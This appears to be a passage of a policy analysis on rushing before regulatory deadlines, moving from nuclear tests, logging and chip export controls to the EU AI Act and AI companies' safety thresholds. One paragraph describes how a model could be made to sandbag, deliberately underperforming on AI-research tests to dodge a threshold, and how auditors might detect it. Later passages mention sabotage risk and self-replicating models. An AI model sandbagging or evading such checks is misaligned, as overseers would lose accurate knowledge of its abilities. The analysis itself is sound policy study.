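The Soviet tests are harder to interpret. The Soviet Union carried out ten tests between 13 and 22 March 1958 and announced its own halt on 31 March. It resumed testing on 30 September and carried out 19 tests by 25 October. The timing fits a rush before the same deadline, but the dates alone don't show that the deadline caused the autumn series. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had agreed only to talks on 31 October, not to a moratorium, and two more Soviet tests followed on 1 and 3 November. The autumn series may have been a response to the American tests, or a way to test devices that had accumulated over the six-month halt.

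Britain fired four shots at Christmas Island between 22 August and 23 September. The first came on the day of Eisenhower's announcement, so the British must have planned it earlier. They stopped five weeks before the date. Again, the timing is the only evidence.

After 3 November 1958, none of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing on 15 September, according to the Nevada National Security Site. It had dismantled much of its testing equipment during the pause, while the Soviet Union appeared to have prepared its series for a long time.

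Judged only by the number of tests, the American rush made up in advance for much of the pause. The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958. Spread over 1958, 1959 and 1960, that is about 26 a year, roughly the average for the three previous record years. It would probably have tested more without the moratorium, since the numbers had been rising. Test counts are also a crude measure of progress in weapons design, which continued throughout the pause. Eisenhower had told the laboratories to keep up the pace of development.

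### Landowners who cut trees early

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill a protected animal or damage its habitat. On private land, the habitat rule applies only where the animal is present. An owner whose forest would suit a protected bird but doesn't yet have one can legally cut the trees to keep the bird from coming.

The red-cockaded woodpecker gives owners a strong reason to cut early. It lives in old pine forest and usually nests in trees more than 70 years old. Under 1985 guidelines, a private owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, a family group built around one breeding pair. Estimates of the timber income lost per colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. By the condition above, an owner who saw a 20% chance of restrictions would accept a loss of $6,000 to $40,000 to avoid them. The loss from cutting early was often small, because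 southern pine grown purely for timber is ready to cut after 30 to 35 years.

Lueck and Michael tested whether owners behaved this way. They used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, first visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had cut the trees on 385 of them. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. They estimated how the number of colonies affected the chance that an owner would cut, after allowing for the age and species of the trees, soil quality, type of owner and timber value.

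Lueck and Michael predicted that a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being cut during the period. With seven colonies the chance was 44.3%, and with 171, the average for the area where the birds were most common, it was 50.9%. That is 6.8 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than with no colonies. In a second analysis, moving from seven colonies to 171 lowered the average age of the trees at harvest by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael thought a few owners had probably changed their plans a great deal and most had changed nothing. For example, the average would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70.

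Their estimates imply that owners across the region cut between about 5,100 and 15,100 extra acres of mature pine over the period. Under ideal conditions, that land could have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The state's main woodpecker area had only 371 active colonies in 1990.

This is better evidence of cause than a series of dates, because it compares owners who faced different risks at the same time. A general rise in timber prices, for instance, would have affected plots with and without woodpeckers nearby. But it is not an experiment, and the plots with the most colonies around them were concentrated in one part of the state, the Sandhills. The analysis includes no variable for region, so if owners there had some other reason to cut early, it would look like an effect of the woodpeckers.

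The headline result is also less statistically secure than it appears. The number of colonies within five miles, where the threat should have been greatest, had no significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that some plots this close to colonies already had woodpeckers, so their owners could not legally cut the timber. The counts at 10 and 15 miles were significant, but on a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Some of the results would miss the usual cut-off for significance on a two-tailed test.

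Other studies support parts of the finding. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and more likely to clear the whole stand when they did. But an earlier paper by one of the researchers behind the finding, Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), found that forestry companies responded to the threat and other private owners did not. This may be because companies watch the rules more closely. If so, AI developers, which have lawyers and policy staff, are more like the forestry companies than like families that own woodland.

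In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. Two rule changes that decade reduced the gain from cutting early, so the theory predicts less of it. A draft manual in 1992 roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and from 1995 an owner who looked after an existing group of birds could get a promise of no further restrictions. However, the follow-up alone cannot rule out another explanation, that the earlier result for the 1980s was unreliable.

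The finding has long been used in political arguments. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed four studies and argued that the Act may harm species on private land. Lueck and Michael did not go that far. They pointed out that the Act also stopped owners from cutting forest where woodpeckers already lived, and that nobody had the data to say which effect was larger, so the Act could have caused a rush to log and still done more good than harm.

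These owners had no fixed deadline, since a woodpecker might arrive next year or never. Landowners had a more definite warning in 1999, when North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, and the response was far larger. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months. On a smaller scale, Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that residents of Boiling Spring Lakes applied for permission to clear their land in 2006 as soon as the government told them it was mapping woodpecker habitat. Neither account includes a comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for so many owners to start draining wetlands at the same time.

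### Chips bought before export rules

Leading AI models need specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting their sale to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the largest supplier, responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. Chinese companies could expect the US to restrict those chips too.

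In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800 chips, one of the weaker models, for delivery that year. The other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024.

The new restrictions, announced on 17 October 2023, covered the A800 and were supposed to take effect a month later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS's new limits on chipmaking equipment would take effect on 17 November, while the public could comment until 18 December. Additions to a list of restricted companies took effect on 17 October itself. On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that officials had made the new requirement for its chips effective immediately. This was before buyers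 who had rushed to order chips for 2024 could receive them.

Chinese companies also ordered more H20s, a still weaker model that Nvidia introduced afterwards, than they received. The technology news site The Information reported that they ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell them. According to its accounts for the quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before that date and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

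The timing of these orders makes a rush plausible, and some buyers evidently had the rules in mind, but the orders don't show how much of the demand was due to the rules. Chinese companies were also racing to build chatbots in 2023, and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 set off a new wave of AI spending. Separating these effects would require comparing purchases of chips that buyers expected to lose access to with purchases of similar chips that they expected to remain available, much as Lueck and Michael compared forests near woodpeckers with forests farther away.

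Buyers also risk rushing to beat a rule that is never enforced. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips that covered most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which gave them four months to act. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

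Chinese companies may have gained from that decision in another way. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that they had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell models, without the required licences. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence all along, wherever their subsidiaries were. But it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop their existing use of their chips. Buyers who expect such leniency have more reason to buy early.

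American export policy has also loosened at times. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that allowed some sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which BIS would previously have been expected to refuse. Exporters had to meet several conditions, including safeguards against remote use by unauthorized customers. A company that had paid a high price for older chips in 2025 might have done better to wait. Chips also lose value quickly, which is a large part of the cost of buying them before they are needed.

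### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing chips. Early in 2026, the House of Representatives voted to close this route by passing the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Anyone who relied on rented chips then had good reason to expect a restriction, although the bill still had to pass the Senate and had no binding date.

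BIS acted about ten months later. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency adopts before taking comments. So there was no public draft to serve as an official warning.

Skipping the draft doesn't prove that BIS aimed to prevent a rush, though it is an obvious way to do so. The agency had also used interim final rules in October 2023 and for the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave exporters four months to comply. Governments often skip prior comment on national security matters to act quickly or to avoid revealing their plans. Whatever BIS intended, it could not undo the House's public warning.

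Advance notice also helps customers less when they rent computing power, because computing time can't be stockpiled as chips can. A developer that expected to lose access could sign longer contracts, which might be worthless once the supplier needed a licence, or it could run as much training as possible before the deadline. The second option would rush the research itself, and it works only if the developer has experiments ready to run.

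### Why it is easier to buy early than to finish research early

Buying a chip or cutting down a tree takes one decision and a known amount of money. The buyer or logger knows roughly how long the job will take, so rushing greatly improves the chance of meeting the deadline. Even a half-filled order is useful, since a company that wanted 100,000 chips and got 50,000 before the deadline can still use the ones that arrived.

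Research is harder to rush than a purchase. Later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and the next one may fail. Extra money also speeds research up less, because adding computing power without adding labour brings less than proportionate gains. If a rule stops the work just before the crucial experiment, much of the extra spending may be wasted.

Hardtack II falls somewhere in between. The laboratories fired more devices by working longer hours and using more shafts and balloons, but they had far less control over whether the devices worked. No more than seven designs accounted for at least 29 of the 37 tests, so many of the shots were attempts to fix the same few problems. Some were only four or five days apart, which left little time to understand a failure before the next attempt.

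Most of those designs were already well advanced when Eisenhower set the date. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to bring forward the training of a model whose design is settled, or the tests needed before its release. But Livermore began a light hydrogen device in the spring and tested it in July, so a laboratory can sometimes rush the earlier stages too. Automated researchers might make this more common, since a company could put many more of them on a problem within hours if it had the chips.

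An early purchase also affects the lead time later than a research rush does. A research rush completes some of the remaining work before the rule takes effect. Stored chips do nothing until someone installs them, and their main value is to keep research going after the rule takes effect. The toy rule halves the pace of research when six months of work remain, so that work takes twelve months. If stored chips let a developer continue at three-quarters of the normal pace instead, the work takes eight months. Takeoff then comes four months sooner, even though nobody did research faster before the deadline.

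## Legal thresholds with a known start date: the EU AI Act and American bills

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, began on 2 August 2025, giving developers a year's notice. Developers got two more years to comply for any model they had already put on the European market. This is a *legacy exemption*, a provision that exempts whatever existed before the binding date or gives it more time. Developers had an obvious reason to hurry, because a model released on 1 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, while one released a day later had to comply at once.

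### How the EU treats large models

The AI Act sorts models by training compute, counted in operations such as a single addition or multiplication. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of serious harm across a whole market or society, but the developer can contest this.

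All developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency and copyright requirements. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

These duties carried no fines for the first year, until the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. When the guidelines came out, EUbusiness reported that the AI Office would work closely with developers during that year to help them comply. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

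In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The amendments also clarified a more generous legacy exemption for high-risk systems. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the binding date can keep selling identical units with no new obligations until it significantly changes the design. The Act's bans have no such exemption. From 2 December 2026, for example, nobody may sell or use AI intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, however old the system is.

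### Little sign of a rush in 2025

If developers hurried to qualify for the extra two years, major releases should have bunched up before 2 August 2025 and thinned out afterwards. Several leading models came out around that time:

| Model | Developer | Release in 2025 | Distance from 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May | 72 days before |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (stable version) | Google | 17 June | 46 days before |
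| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 24 days before |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August | 3 days after |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 5 days after |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September | 58 days after |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November | 108 days after |

Two of the leading developers missed the date by less than a week, so they had the most to gain from hurrying. Claude Opus 4.1 was an update of a model from May, so Anthropic could perhaps have argued that it already existed. GPT-5, however, began a new generation. OpenAI either could not launch it six days sooner or didn't think two more years to comply were worth the effort.

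Grok 4 came out just early enough to qualify, so xAI may have rushed to meet the cutoff, but it also had rivals to keep up with. We can't distinguish the two motives from release dates. The evidence for a rush would be stronger if developers had brought forward their European launches but not their American ones, since the law covers only the European market.

The exemption probably helped developers little. It covered one model at a time, and the leading developers release several a year. If Anthropic had launched Opus 4.1 a week earlier, it would still have had to comply for Sonnet 4.5 less than two months later. Several companies also had their own safety policies, so they were already doing part of what the law required. The clearest benefit was extra time to publish a summary of the training data, which the law firm Paul Weiss explains was due immediately for a new model and by August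 2027 for an older one.

Developers also learned the details late. According to PPC Land's timeline, the Commission published its final guidelines on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began. A company can't easily plan a rush around an exemption without knowing how much the exemption will save.

Even a clear rush to release models would have been weak evidence about lead time, because the cut-off depended on when European customers could get a model, and a company can use the model in its own research for months before then.

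### Models below the threshold

Developers can also respond to a compute threshold by training a model just small enough to stay under it. This is hard to detect from the model's size. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or short piece of text, that the model learns from. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a third of the EU threshold.

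But DeepSeek had good reason to limit its training compute regardless of the EU's threshold, because American export rules restricted the chips it could buy. One model well below the threshold is therefore poor evidence that developers are avoiding it. A cluster of models at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with few just above 10^25, would be much better evidence.

Developers will also drop below a fixed threshold without trying. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every six months, as Forethought estimated, it falls tenfold in about 20 months. A model that took 10^26 operations in August 2025 would take 10^25 by April 2027. If software improved twice as fast, the same drop would take ten months. The threshold would then stop covering models of a given ability just as automated research was speeding up. The Commission can adjust its threshold, but it would have to keep doing so.

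A threshold based on measured capability doesn't have this problem, since a more efficient model with the same abilities still crosses it. But a company could evade it by deliberately making its models underperform on tests of AI research. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, auditors could detect this *sandbagging* by training the model further on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to review the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Both checks require access to the company's internal models, which outsiders mostly lack.

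### How an exemption rewards finishing early

Suppose a law requires 90 days of safety tests before a company may use a new model for AI research, and the law becomes binding on 1 January. A company expects to finish its next model on 20 January, so it could start using the model on 20 April. By hurrying, it could finish on 30 December, 21 days sooner.

If the law exempts models finished before 1 January, the company can use the model from 30 December, 111 days earlier than planned. Twenty-one of those days come from faster work and 90 from the exemption. If the law instead covers any use of an untested model from 1 January, the company has to stop using the model after two days and wait until the tests finish on 30 March. It gains roughly the 21 days it saved by working faster, as it would at any other time of year.

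The difference also affects the lead time. If the model doubles the pace of research, using it for 90 more days produces 180 days' worth of research instead of 90. The remaining work also goes twice as fast, so takeoff comes about 45 days sooner under the law with the exemption.

A rule on use removes the extra reward for finishing a particular model by a particular day, but it doesn't remove every reason to rush. The company can still run as much research as possible on its existing models before 1 January, and it keeps whatever it discovers.

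### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes much further than the EU's rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They unveiled it 20 days later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

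The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

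The bill's list of six "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence, matters most for lead time. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical account, explains that nobody could develop, possess or fund a system with even one of these traits, or deploy it, even internally.

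A company would gain very little by finishing such a model just before the ban, because it would have to give the model up. The bill therefore avoids the main weakness of a legacy exemption. It would also cover unreleased AI, which a law based on release dates can miss.

The bill's wording is vague, though. Reason points out that people could dispute whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The sponsors had said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that meets the threshold, companies crossed it before anyone proposed it, and the bill would outlaw models that millions of people use. On a narrower reading, the bill might not apply until research is almost fully automated, which could be after takeoff has begun.

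Companies that expected the ban would still have a reason to hurry. Until it took effect, they could run their automated researchers as hard as possible, and they would keep the algorithms and experimental results even if they lost the models. The penalties, up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, make companies more likely to obey the ban, but also increase the value of any research they can complete before it.

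How much anyone hurries depends on whether they expect the bill to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled. Democrats won both houses in November, and Casar now wants a narrower bill that deals only with recursive self-improvement. But President Trump has resisted more oversight and could veto it. The current bill lapses in January unless it passes first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Companies therefore have months of warning but no binding date.

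### Other American bills and California's SB 53

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, another bill in Congress, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket's summary. A company that deployed such a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Because the fine grows for as long as the system stays in use, launching early gives little protection unless the law expressly exempts older systems.

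A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop work on large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. According to congress.wiki, the ban would cover both starting and continuing construction, so a company would have a strong incentive to finish a nearly complete building before the ban took effect, but no reason to rush to break ground on a new one.

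California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The duties apply to the company regardless of how old its models are.

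SB 53 gives developers a small incentive to launch early. It requires them to publish a safety report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 all came out between 18 November and 11 December 2025, after the governor signed the law but before it took effect, so they didn't need one. Fierce competition for customers that autumn is a simpler explanation for the timing than a rush to avoid the law, though the dates would fit either. The companies had little to gain from rushing, because all three published safety documents with these models anyway and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

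The American and European rules differ mainly in what they attach to:

| What the rule attaches to | Example | Reward for finishing a model before the binding date | Likely way to avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of release | EU deadline for older models | Two more years to comply | Release an early version in time |
| Training compute | 10^25 or 10^26 operations | None, unless older models are exempt | Train a smaller, more efficient model |
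| Measured capability | "Precursor" traits | Little, if possession is also illegal | Hide abilities or avoid testing for them |
| Use inside the company | AI Futures Project's limit on models that do AI research | Only the time saved by working faster | Disguise AI research as other work |

The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk depend on both training compute and release date, so a developer could have put off complying for two years by releasing its model before the rules took effect, or avoided them altogether by keeping training compute below the threshold.

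### How much notice to give

Governments have good reasons to announce a threshold early, because companies need time to set up tests and hire people to run them, and regulators need time to prepare too. Even with two years' notice, the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

Early notice also gives companies time to find out what the law means, which matters more when the penalties are severe. Reason notes that the criminal penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that misjudged whether its model "greatly" accelerated research could face them. With several months' warning, the developer could ask the regulator for clarification or challenge the wording in court.

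Public consent is harder to get quickly. Casar told reporters that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. If elected lawmakers are to set the limits instead, they have to debate them publicly. Congress could shorten the time between passing a law and enforcing it, but developers will still follow the months of debate beforehand.

The main reason to give short notice is that AI research may now move faster than legislation. A year's notice, like the EU's, could use up the whole lead time if the forecasts for 2027 are right. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Its simplest option would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would stop them training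 new models. It warns that companies might still generate training data and save it for later.

Lawmakers could also announce a threshold early without rewarding developers who rush to beat it, by exempting only models that existed on the day they introduced the bill. Governments sometimes do this with tax changes to stop people rearranging their affairs before the vote. Dropping the exemption would be simpler but harder on companies with older models. The Commission acknowledged that developers might struggle to make such models comply even by August 2027. For instance, a company that didn't keep good records of its training data in 2023 may be unable to reconstruct them.

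Rules on ongoing use need no exemption of that kind, but they are harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work inside the company counted as AI research. Nobody yet has a tested way to do this across a whole company, whereas release dates are public and training compute is fairly easy to estimate. Governments would need to train the auditors and get them inside the companies before the binding date, which is a reason to announce such a rule early.

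## Companies' own thresholds for automated AI research

The leading AI companies wrote their own thresholds before legislators did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Unlike a law, a company's own threshold has no binding date. It starts to apply when the company decides that a model has reached it. The company can reword the threshold until then, so it has little reason to hurry past it. The threshold adds to the lead time only if the company slows down after reaching it.

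### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold at AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic currently applies this threshold only to AI research, where either of two conditions would meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend points to even greater acceleration.

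Doubling the pace is demanding because it means fitting two years of compounding progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be nine times nine, or 81-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which the framework defines as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development"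 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI could pass the speed test only after takeoff had begun, because three months at five times the 2024 pace produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate. A superhuman agent might appear earlier, but a critique titled *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework doesn't explain how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The critique also objects that OpenAI assesses itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, but not its ability to improve itself.

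The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of a Google research team. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's description of the danger as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could let other powerful models spread unsafely. Protecting a model from theft would reduce that danger, but it wouldn't slow the company's own use of the model for research.

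### Anthropic's threshold from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times, and it has also changed what it promises to do there:

| Version | Threshold for AI research | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | None of its own | Pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready |
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
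| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | The same, with different safeguards for each level |
| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | Public goals and risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| July 2026 | Double the earlier pace, with more acceleration likely | Unchanged |

Anthropic's 2023 policy focused more on models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't need stronger safeguards straight away. It also added the threshold for AI research, because automated research might bring advances too fast for the company to evaluate.

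By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower of the two levels, the automation of entry-level research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) stated in its log of changes to the policy on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

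Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. A complete rewrite was probably under way well before 10 February, and Anthropic was already publishing much of what the lower threshold would have required. The change may therefore not have been an attempt to escape that obligation before it applied, although the timing fits one. The rewrite did remove a more demanding promise, which was to stop if Anthropic's safeguards weren't good enough, whatever its competitors did.

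### Why Anthropic gave up pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the risk from a whole industry. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also found its old lists of required safeguards too rigid. It now recommends industry-wide standards and commits to less itself.

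Anthropic's old promise to pause was most useful if other companies copied it. Suppose that Anthropic reaches its threshold first and needs four months to finish its safeguards, while a rival one month behind continues at the same speed. If Anthropic pauses, the first takeoff anywhere is delayed by one month, and Anthropic ends the pause three months behind the rival. If the rival has made the same promise and keeps it, takeoff is delayed by four months and Anthropic keeps its lead.

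A one-month delay still has some value, and a public pause might have pressured the rival or governments. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. That leaves the decision to its managers when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is only as careful as its lead allows. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic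 must then delay until it can match them.

Readers of the February version found the threshold ambiguous because "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic answered that it meant capabilities, which is the harder threshold to meet by Cotra's calculations.

The July revision considered a case in which AI doubles the speed of research but a chip shortage halves it, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. If the shortage ended, however, the pace of progress would double within a short time, and the threshold would have given no warning. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

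The new wording became hard to apply almost immediately, when METR found in autumn that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. The July exclusion wouldn't apply, since the overall pace had risen. Whether the threshold has been met depends on which earlier pace is used for comparison and, ultimately, on Anthropic's own judgement.

Little would change if Anthropic found that its threshold had been met. It would have to get an outside review of any risk report from which it had removed important information, and METR has already reviewed part of one. Research would slow only in the two competitive situations, and Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor was close because OpenAI is openly building an automated researcher.

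### How one company's haste reaches another

OpenAI's framework includes a clause on marginal risk, the risk that a company adds to what others already cause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", stay more protective than the other developer.

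When OpenAI published the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was better organised but not "much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

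Such a clause can spread haste from one company to others. In a hypothetical case, three companies each test a new model for 90 days before using it for research. Company A cuts its tests to 20 days. Company B has a clause like OpenAI's, so it cuts its tests to 30 days and is still more careful than A. If B's model doubles the pace of research, B gets 60 more days of use from it and reaches takeoff about 30 days sooner. Company C can do the same. B and C can each argue that their own cut adds little danger, because A is already running a less tested model. Requiring each company to be more careful than A prevents them from repeatedly undercutting one another, but it makes everyone's standard depend on the least careful developer.

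OpenAI's actual clause is probably weaker than this for automated research. At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI requires only better security, and relaxing that requirement would save little research time. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what a competitor was doing with an unreleased model, so the clause is much easier to use after a public release. Disclosure of the kind METR obtained from Anthropic could have the unwanted effect of making the clause easier to use for internal models too.

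Anthropic's policy allows similar reasoning. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors pose the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to match careful competitors, which can spread caution. But this promise applies only with strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier, whereas one careless developer is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause.

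A binding rule for everyone would remove the need for these clauses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for one in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the companies' frameworks, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist.

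### What happened at OpenAI's first Critical threshold

OpenAI has not announced that any model is Critical for self-improvement, but it has rated one Critical for cybersecurity, where the framework contains the same promise to halt. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might qualify, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model within days, with stronger safeguards.

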